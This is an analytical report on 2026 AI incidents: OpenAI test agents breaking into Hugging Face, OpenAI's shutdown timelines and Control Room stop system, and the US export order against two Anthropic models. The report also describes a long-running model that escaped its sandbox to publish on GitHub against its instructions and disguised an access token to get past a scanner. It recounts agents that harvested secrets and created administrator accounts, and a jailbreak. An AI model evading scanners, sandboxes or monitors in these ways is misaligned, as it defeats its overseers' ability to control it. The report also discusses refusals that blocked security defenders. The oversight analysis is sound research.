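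Hugging Face's security team stopped the attacking agents by cutting network access. Staff were already working to end the intrusion when they recovered the logs used in the reconstruction, so the reconstruction can't have prompted that effort. GLM-5.2 may well have helped with the cleanup, since a list of stolen credentials shows which ones to replace. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping the activity, so AI may have played some role in the containment, but OpenAI does not say what those agents did or which model they ran on.

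### Whether the safeguards do more harm than good

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took the episode as proof that the safeguards are a mistake. He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models "handle without issue," and said the limits only made the United States less competitive. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, made a more careful version of the argument to Reuters. He said that if rules restrict honest defenders while attackers can get capable models elsewhere, the defenders are at a disadvantage that will grow as open models improve.

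Whether this argument is right depends on how far behind the open models are. Forlini cites a Business Insider report that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.8. If so, blocking a request on Opus does little to stop an attacker who can run GLM-5.2, but it still hinders a defender. The argument is weaker for Fable 5, a stronger model, because an attacker who is refused by Fable has no open model of the same quality to use instead.

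The break-in is also a poor test of whether safeguards stop attackers. Hugging Face correctly pointed out that its attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own investigators were. But this was because OpenAI had turned off its filters for an experiment, not because a criminal had talked a commercial model out of its safeguards or switched to an open one. The security company Sophos notes the irony that people had expected open-weight models to serve attackers and closed models to serve defenders. The episode shows that safeguards can delay a defender at a bad moment, but it does not show how many attacks they prevent, which also matters when judging their value.

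Hugging Face wrote in its first report that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and that the company was passing its feedback to the providers. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to have it ready before an attack.

Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further. He wrote on X that defenders everywhere need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones." He told Forlini that in the middle of an incident a company can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get its account flagged. Delangue runs a business built on open models and has long opposed restrictions on them, so his broad claim is unsurprising. His narrower complaint is harder to dismiss, because his company had just been through it. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, published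 in The Batch, reports that its author's team had recently had a similar experience.

The claim that refusals are driving customers to Chinese companies is less well supported. Reuters reported that GLM-5.2 was climbing the usage charts on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, and that shares in its maker, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), had risen nearly nine-fold since January. But most of that rise can't have come from an episode Hugging Face disclosed only in mid-July. Reuters gives a simpler reason for the popularity of such models: they come close to the American ones and cost less. Refusals may also lead some security teams to choose Chinese models, but nobody has counted how many.

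Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, agreed that the safeguards were giving competitors an opening but did not want American companies to remove them. He suggested that the companies stop applying one refusal policy to everybody and instead control which users get which abilities.

### Vetted access for defenders

Kothari's suggestion follows from the weakness of the filters. If the text of a request can't show whether the sender is a defender, the obvious alternative is for the provider to check who the sender is beforehand. OpenAI already had a program for this, called Trusted Access for Cyber. In May 2026, the company described it as a framework based on identity and trust, which makes its models more useful to verified defenders.

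| Level of access in May 2026 | Intended use |
|---|---|
| Standard GPT-5.5 | General use, with the ordinary safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defensive work, including malware analysis and checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Specialized work such as authorized attacks on a client's systems to test them |

Members of the program get fewer automatic refusals, but SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI still blocks activity such as stealing credentials, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems. Hugging Face's request looks like the malware analysis that the program permits, but it also involved a large number of stolen credentials, and it is unclear how the remaining filters would have treated them.

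OpenAI added Hugging Face to the program only after the break-in, and invited other defenders to apply. Anthropic also gives some organizations selective access. Before it released Fable 5 to everyone, it had given about 200 organizations the more powerful Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to SC Media. Alongside Fable 5, it released the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, as Mythos 5. So a version of Fable that might have done the work existed in July, but Hugging Face used the restricted one.

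Vetting works best for organizations that know they will need it. A company that discovers an intrusion on a Saturday night can't wait for an application to go through, and a small company may never have thought of applying. An attacker who takes over a vetted account also gets its privileges. And vetting does nothing about the second problem, because a vetted user of a hosted model still has to send the logs, including the credentials in them, to the provider.

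For these reasons, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends that defenders test their commercial model on real malicious files before they need it, and also keep a model that they can run locally. Running a large model locally requires hardware and specialists. Hugging Face has both, but readers commenting on its disclosure asked whether a smaller firm could manage with a smaller model.

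The providers' changes since July have mostly widened access for selected users. In August OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its program for security companies and other partners, and offered them a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* describes identity checks, agreed limits on each partner's work, monitoring and human review. A business that is suddenly attacked benefits mainly if its security supplier is one of the partners.

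In the same month, Anthropic showed that a provider can also make the filter itself more precise. It had launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, with advice from outside experts, to describe harmless uses in detail. The change did not cover cybersecurity. The same method could help with some security work, such as questions about patching, but probably less with live attack code, where the harmless and harmful requests may be identical.

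### The argument over open-weight models

Hugging Face disclosed the attack while Washington was arguing about the kind of model the company had used to analyze it. Moonshot, another Chinese company, had just released a strong open model called Kimi K3. Within days of the disclosure, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Opponents of a ban could now cite an American company that had used such a model in an emergency.

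Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, made the case most fully. He accepts that Chinese models may contain hidden backdoors and that they undercut American competitors. But he argues that if the government had banned them for those reasons, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that had already refused, and could not have defended itself properly. He wants policymakers to test which models help working security teams instead of judging them by country.

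Sherman overstates what Hugging Face would have lost. The company had itself cut off the agents, so losing GLM-5.2 would mainly have made its investigation slower and less complete. A ban on Chinese models alone would also have left it free to run an American open-weight model, although the best open models are Chinese. A slow investigation is still harmful when nobody yet knows which credentials an intruder has taken. A ban would hurt attackers less than a company like Hugging Face, because attackers could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

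The safeguards on hosted models strengthen the case against banning open models. Strict filters are easier to justify while a defender they block can use an open model instead. If the government banned open models and the providers kept their July filters, a company outside the vetted programs would have no capable model for this kind of work. A government that wanted such a ban would therefore need to extend vetted access to far more defenders, and do so quickly.

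## How OpenAI stopped its own models

OpenAI paused or shut down its own models several times between the spring and autumn of 2026. It owned the weights, controlled the computers and made each decision itself, so these cases are a fair guide to how fast a developer can stop a model without outside approval. In the best documented case, OpenAI took 32 days from the first alert to stop the last running copy.

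### The long-running model disclosed on July 20

On July 20, the day before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company described a separate case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It involved a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. A limited group inside the company was using the model under monitoring. When earlier models ran into the limits of a sandbox, they gave up and went back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way out.

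In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat program. But the contest's instructions ask entrants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then published its method there.

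In another case, the model noticed that other systems had private solutions to its problem, so it tried to get them from the test's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access token. The model then disguised the token and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI said that each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not, and that its existing controls judged one step at a time.

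OpenAI then paused internal access to the model. It gave no dates for the pause, but wrote on July 20 that it had begun restoring access "several weeks ago", so it probably began doing so before the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI restored only limited internal access to the model, under stricter controls. It built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session. If the model seems to be getting around a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

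Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, but it timed out. The test is evidence that the safeguards helped, but it doesn't show by how much, because OpenAI published no counts and a model doesn't always misbehave in the same way when a situation is replayed. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention since restoring access.

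Pausing the model could not take back what it had already published. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest, wrote one of them. The submission harmed nobody because it only described a better way to train a small model, but if the model had published a stolen password, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

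### From the first alert to the last copy

The shutdown after the Hugging Face intrusion took much longer and involved many more people. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the report's key findings, but the outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research looked only at events up to July 13. What is known about how OpenAI shut the models down therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

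| Date | What OpenAI did | Days since the June 27 alert |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Investigated an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 0 |
| July 5 | Took the compromised package store offline | 8 |
| July 7 | Resumed its hacking tests | 10 |
| July 19 | Received a new alert and began stopping ExploitGym runs | 22 |
| July 20 | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all | 23 |
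| July 23 | Had reports that all work with the research prototype's model family was shut down | 26 |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and inference related to the prototype, and to models derived from it | 28 |
| July 29 | Shut down one more version it had since found | 32 |

The first delay came from a judgment call. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which software checks many network connections to see which are open. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems. They knew much of what was happening two weeks before any agent ran a command at Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

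On July 5 the staff acted much faster. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt package store online at 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. But they treated the problem as a compromised server, and once they repaired it, they let the hacking tests resume. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

The leaders handling the July 5 incident missed the significance of the message board, even though the June responders had identified it. OpenAI concedes in its shorter account that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response."

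Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was harsher in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Casar (2026) wrote that the company's systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5 and that "in each case, evaluations were allowed to continue." That is accurate for June 27, but in July the hacking tests did stop for about two days. Restarting them gave the agents the route they used to reach Hugging Face.

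The delay from July 8 to July 19 was in detection. The agents were online for eleven and a half days before an alert led anyone to stop them. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct, but it had not applied them to these tests. It says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely and improving its monitoring. A day's warning would still have been enough to prevent the break-in if someone had acted on it.

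The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. The alert was about unusual use of credentials, so staff first had to work out that a test was causing it. Meanwhile, at 14:43, the agents were reading 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud services, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the responders began stopping runs, an agent solved a hacking task in the way the test intended.

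Stopping the runs left everything the agents had built in place, so in the first hours of July 20 responders ended six programs the agents had set up, disabled 311 folders and stores used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They then blocked ExploitGym and at first denied the research sandboxes all outbound network access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused frontier models across its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It soon reopened a more restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

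OpenAI spent most of the last nine days finding every copy. Training produces many saved versions of a model's weights, called checkpoints, and researchers build further models from them. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with the prototype's family was shut down. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the prototype and the models derived from it, which suggests that the earlier reports had not covered everything. On July 29 it shut down another checkpoint from the family, which had so little traffic that it was presumably easy to miss.

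OpenAI kept the weights, so it could still restart the model. The company moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys.

This model was easier to shut down than most will be, because it had no customers, few staff used it, and every copy OpenAI has reported was on systems the company controlled. OpenAI still took ten days after the July 19 alert to stop the last version. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, stayed on sale throughout, and OpenAI said the events did not affect the availability of its products.

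### The August slowdown and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI also began to pause training, which stops a model from becoming more capable but does not by itself stop existing versions from acting. On August 18 it announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them by attacking them. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones, and the hold was still in place on August 26.

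Hugging Face was only one reason for the halt. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The Australian newspaper Shepparton News reported that OpenAI did not answer a question about when the two weeks had begun. Condon (2026) places the halt in July in the Associated Press article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

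The same announcement set out a rule for stopping a run. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence as a whole. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

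Under this rule, staff from August needed a reason to let a test continue and were to stop it if they were unsure. On June 27 they had needed a reason to stop the test. The user of the long-running model decides whether a paused session should continue, but after a severe alert the paged teams decide. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

If both half-hour targets are met, a severe case should take about an hour from the first concern to the pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored, though this varies widely between jobs. The company requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, a rule it added after determining on August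 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

### The letter to Congress

On August 10, Casar and 28 other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to demand its logs and a fuller account of the intrusion (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). OpenAI replied to Casar and Doris Matsui, another House Democrat. Casar dates the reply to August 31, but The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates it to September 2, the day Casar responded.

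OpenAI told lawmakers that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" for AI systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It also said it would watch more closely which tools its models use and what steps they take, and that it had made it harder for models being tested to reach the internet.

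Most of this was already public. Five days before the letter, OpenAI had written that it wanted "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as an end goal. Its technical report listed two projects toward this goal. One is a tool that lets responders halt tests across the company by job type, agent type or task, without having to find each run separately. The other would end a test automatically if the people paged did not respond within a short time. At the time of the letter, people still decided whether to stop a test.

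The letter did not include the logs. Casar called the answer insufficient and set a September 15 deadline for a full one. Several of his open questions concern how well OpenAI can stop its models. He asked how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted limits, whether monitoring systems had become disconnected during earlier tests, as Reuters had reported in July, and whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorized action the models took. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) shows that he sent Anthropic much the same complaint about its own incidents that day.

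Without the logs, Congress can't check OpenAI's account of its response, including the intervals above. A count of earlier incidents would be at least as useful, because it would show whether the July case was typical or the company usually notices and stops such behavior quickly.

### The September pause

On September 20, an agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filter and used it to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) draws on the company's incident report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

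In July, the alert that exposed the agents came eleven and a half days after they first accessed the internet, and OpenAI took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. The September case was easier to deal with because it involved one agent instead of many, but even allowing for that, detection was much faster. The time from alert to action fell by only about half. The September response time was also well over the 30 minutes allowed for the most severe alerts, though OpenAI may not have classified this alert as one of them.

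OpenAI disclosed the incident on Friday, September 25, and said it had paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The two-week pause in the summer had covered only one kind of training. The company also said of the model involved, "We will not resume training this particular model."

News reports disagree somewhat about what prompted the pause and when it started. Condon writes that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing another problem, in which agents searching federal government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge, dates the pause from September 20, the day of the escape. Stan's account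 links the pause to the escape most directly, because it presents the pause alongside OpenAI's own report on the escaped agent. The government-website incidents are a less likely reason to stop everything at once, because they were months old and, as far as the agencies could tell, had exposed no private information.

OpenAI set a condition for resuming but no date. It would start again "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and the company itself would judge whether it had met that condition. It expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

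### What the 35 seconds measure

By November, OpenAI had a dedicated emergency stop for its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs that run models across the company's research computers and can stop any of them. These jobs include training, testing and data processing.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report of November 10, describes how OpenAI suspends a job. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model at work. When it finds a problem, it raises an alert or suspends the job, depending on the risk. To suspend a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests inference, which an agent needs to choose its next action, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't.

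Models also stop if Control Room itself fails. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the default is to refuse all inference requests that depend on it until the service returns. A fault in Control Room can therefore interrupt harmless research.

The 35 seconds are the longest time between the instruction to stop a job and the moment the job can no longer produce output. OpenAI counts from the "decision to intervene", and 凤凰网 counts from when Control Room receives the instruction. These two moments should be nearly the same when the monitoring system sends the instruction automatically. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay until the stop is immediate.

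Timing therefore starts after a person or program has noticed the problem and decided to act. In July, noticing and deciding took nearly all the time. A 35-second stop would have made no difference on June 27, when staff decided to let the test run. On July 19 it would have helped only from 17:37, after more than five hours of investigation. It would have been most useful on September 20, when staff knew about the agent within 15 minutes but the automatic stop did not work.

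Control Room could shorten the earlier stages too, because the monitor can suspend a job without waiting for a person. This looks like the first working version of the automated shutdown OpenAI had described to Casar and Matsui. The list of running jobs should also help with the problem of July 29, since a little-used checkpoint would appear on it as soon as someone ran it. The list doesn't cover checkpoints that nobody is running, so OpenAI still has to control the stored weights separately.

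OpenAI says the system connects every research job that uses inference, while 凤凰网 reports that it covers all work on frontier models and that OpenAI is extending it to the rest. The models that customers use run on a separate, more centralized system with its own procedures for taking a model down, and the 35-second figure does not apply to them.

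## The export order against two Anthropic models

Anthropic had much less choice about stopping its models than OpenAI, which decided for itself when to stop. On Friday, June 12, 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain an export license before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within five hours, Anthropic had cut off every customer, including Americans.

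The order restricted foreign access to the models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone because it saw no other way to comply. The order did not require Anthropic to delete the weights or stop running the models for Americans. The bill's sponsors were describing the result when they wrote, in the announcement from Lieu's office, that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems." Other reports follow the order's text and describe it as a restriction on foreigners.

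### From Amazon's warning to Lutnick's letter

Anthropic had released both models on June 9, Fable to the public and the less restricted Mythos to a small group of vetted defenders. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak for Fable. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

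The officials were already uneasy about Anthropic. After the government approved 111 organizations for access to the earlier Mythos model, Anthropic added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, who cite The Washington Post for this, also report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. That may explain why the order covered Mythos too, even though Amazon had been testing Fable.

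A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. An official said the two sides had already been talking for hours. Anthropic did not withdraw the models. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The 90-minute deadline came with the phone call, though some later accounts attach it to the letter. The letter took effect at once, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

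The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports a post by David Sacks, who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would neither fix the flaw nor pull the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, while a source close to Anthropic replied that it had never refused to fix anything. Security experts said a fix would take weeks, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), so on that Friday afternoon Anthropic could in practice meet the demand only by pulling the model.

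### How a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. Those letters concerned particular buyers, while Lutnick's covered exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

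The withdrawal followed in four steps:

1. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export. It brought foreign nationals in American offices under the order, including Anthropic's own staff, though not permanent residents.
2. Lutnick treated use of the models over the internet as an export. Anthropic would therefore need a license before a foreign user could send a single prompt.
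3. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address shows roughly where a customer lives, but not what passport the customer holds.
4. The order allowed no time to build such a check, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Leaving the models on for Americans would have meant breaking the order whenever a foreigner logged in.

With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have kept the models running for organizations it could vet. But the officials probably did not see the wider shutdown as an accident. Before they sent the letter, they had asked for the models to be taken down, and one official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

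### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A jailbreak that gave those abilities to any Fable user would have been serious. Lutnick warned in his letter of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. News Times reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The two reports are compatible because "unacceptable risk" is the test in the export regulations, and Lutnick said the models met it without saying why.

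Amazon seems to have found much less than full access to Mythos. Its researchers got Fable to identify some vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

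Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the test. The administration has published no evidence for its stronger claim, which Sacks phrased as the "operability of a cyber weapon." His position is also hard to reconcile with his statement after the Hugging Face break-in that he saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. According to Anthropic's evidence, the exploit demonstration was one of those tasks.

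Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests advanced models. But people close to the matter told The Irish Times that agencies in the department had tested Fable and approved it for launch only days before its release. Anthropic reports that by June 30 CAISI researchers had tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." Even if CAISI thought the safeguards strong overall but worried about one weakness, that would be a reason to fix the weakness rather than withdraw two models worldwide.

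### Eighteen days without the models

Fable had been available to the public for three days when it became unavailable. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, so most could return to what they had used the week before. The loss was therefore smaller than Anthropic's phrase about a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" suggests.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, nonetheless sued the government on June 23. It said the order had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It is hard to see how the company could have become so dependent on a model in three days, though it may have built its plans around the launch. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that contracts usually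 offer credits for a short outage and a right to terminate after a long one, and that the 18-day shutdown fell between the two.

The order worried foreign customers because it treated allies like adversaries. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. The administration wants other countries to adopt American AI, but Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warns that the cutoff gave them a reason not to.

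Access came back in stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| June 26 | Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. His letter did not mention Fable. |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations. |

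The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during coding and debugging. It may have contributed to Fable's refusals at Hugging Face in July, but it can't explain Claude Opus's refusals.

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's June 30 letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also publicly promised to give government testers early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for the testing.

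It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools can do. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score low on it. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would have given both sides definite criteria to argue about on June 12, when they had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from an emergency.

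### Whether using a model is an export

Lieu's word "awkwardly" fits because both provisions that Lutnick cited require an export, and a person who uses Fable over the internet may not be receiving one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, allows a license requirement when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

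The user receives only text, not the weights or source code. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS also told companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export.

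Congress seems to have shared that understanding. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) takes the vote as a sign that the House thought existing law fell short. The BIS opinions are better evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to clarify existing law.

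One possible answer is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another's answers. If enough answers can reproduce some of a model's abilities, then access to the model leaks technology even though the weights never move. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the Harvard essay compares distillation with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes object code.

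Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department national security lawyer, suggests a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks. If a model writes working attack code for a foreign user, that user has plainly received such information. This argument avoids the problem of "release", but it covers only dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted all of the models' output. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

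The worldwide scope is harder to defend. The military-intelligence provision applies to listed countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to Canadians. Covering Canada could keep a Chinese intelligence officer from opening an account through a company there, but the officer could still use an American's account, which an export rule would not cover. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign intelligence services has a factual basis but calls a license requirement for every foreign person unprecedented.

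Lawyers who studied the order disagreed more in tone than in substance. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground," while Rozenshtein called the framework "facially plausible." Both doubted that it extended to ordinary use over the internet. No court settled the matter because Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

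The officials defended the order mostly on practical grounds. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report in which they called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company. They had few obvious alternatives, since President Trump's June 2 executive order had set up only voluntary testing before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. If the danger was as great as they believed, using a law that fit poorly was arguably better than waiting for Congress to write a new one.

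### Speed without a procedure

The order stopped the hosted models quickly, with little more than a day between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the withdrawal. Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Anthropic's task was also easier than OpenAI's had been with its research prototype, because Anthropic only had to close off access to two products.

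Lifting the order took far longer than imposing it. Anthropic and the government talked daily, but there was no published test for when the models would be safe enough to return. On June 18, Lieu and three other House members, two of them Republicans, asked Lutnick in a letter what the test was, who would apply it and what evidence lay behind the order. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped an interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one.

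Anthropic had a few hours' warning at most. Its customers had none, and the public could not read the order until Bloomberg published it four days later. The June 30 letter did little to prevent a repeat, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that he promised no notice, hearing or appeal before doing so. The firm represented Legion and is hardly neutral, but its description of the letter is specific. A lawsuit is a poor substitute for an appeal because the government can end the restriction before a judge rules.

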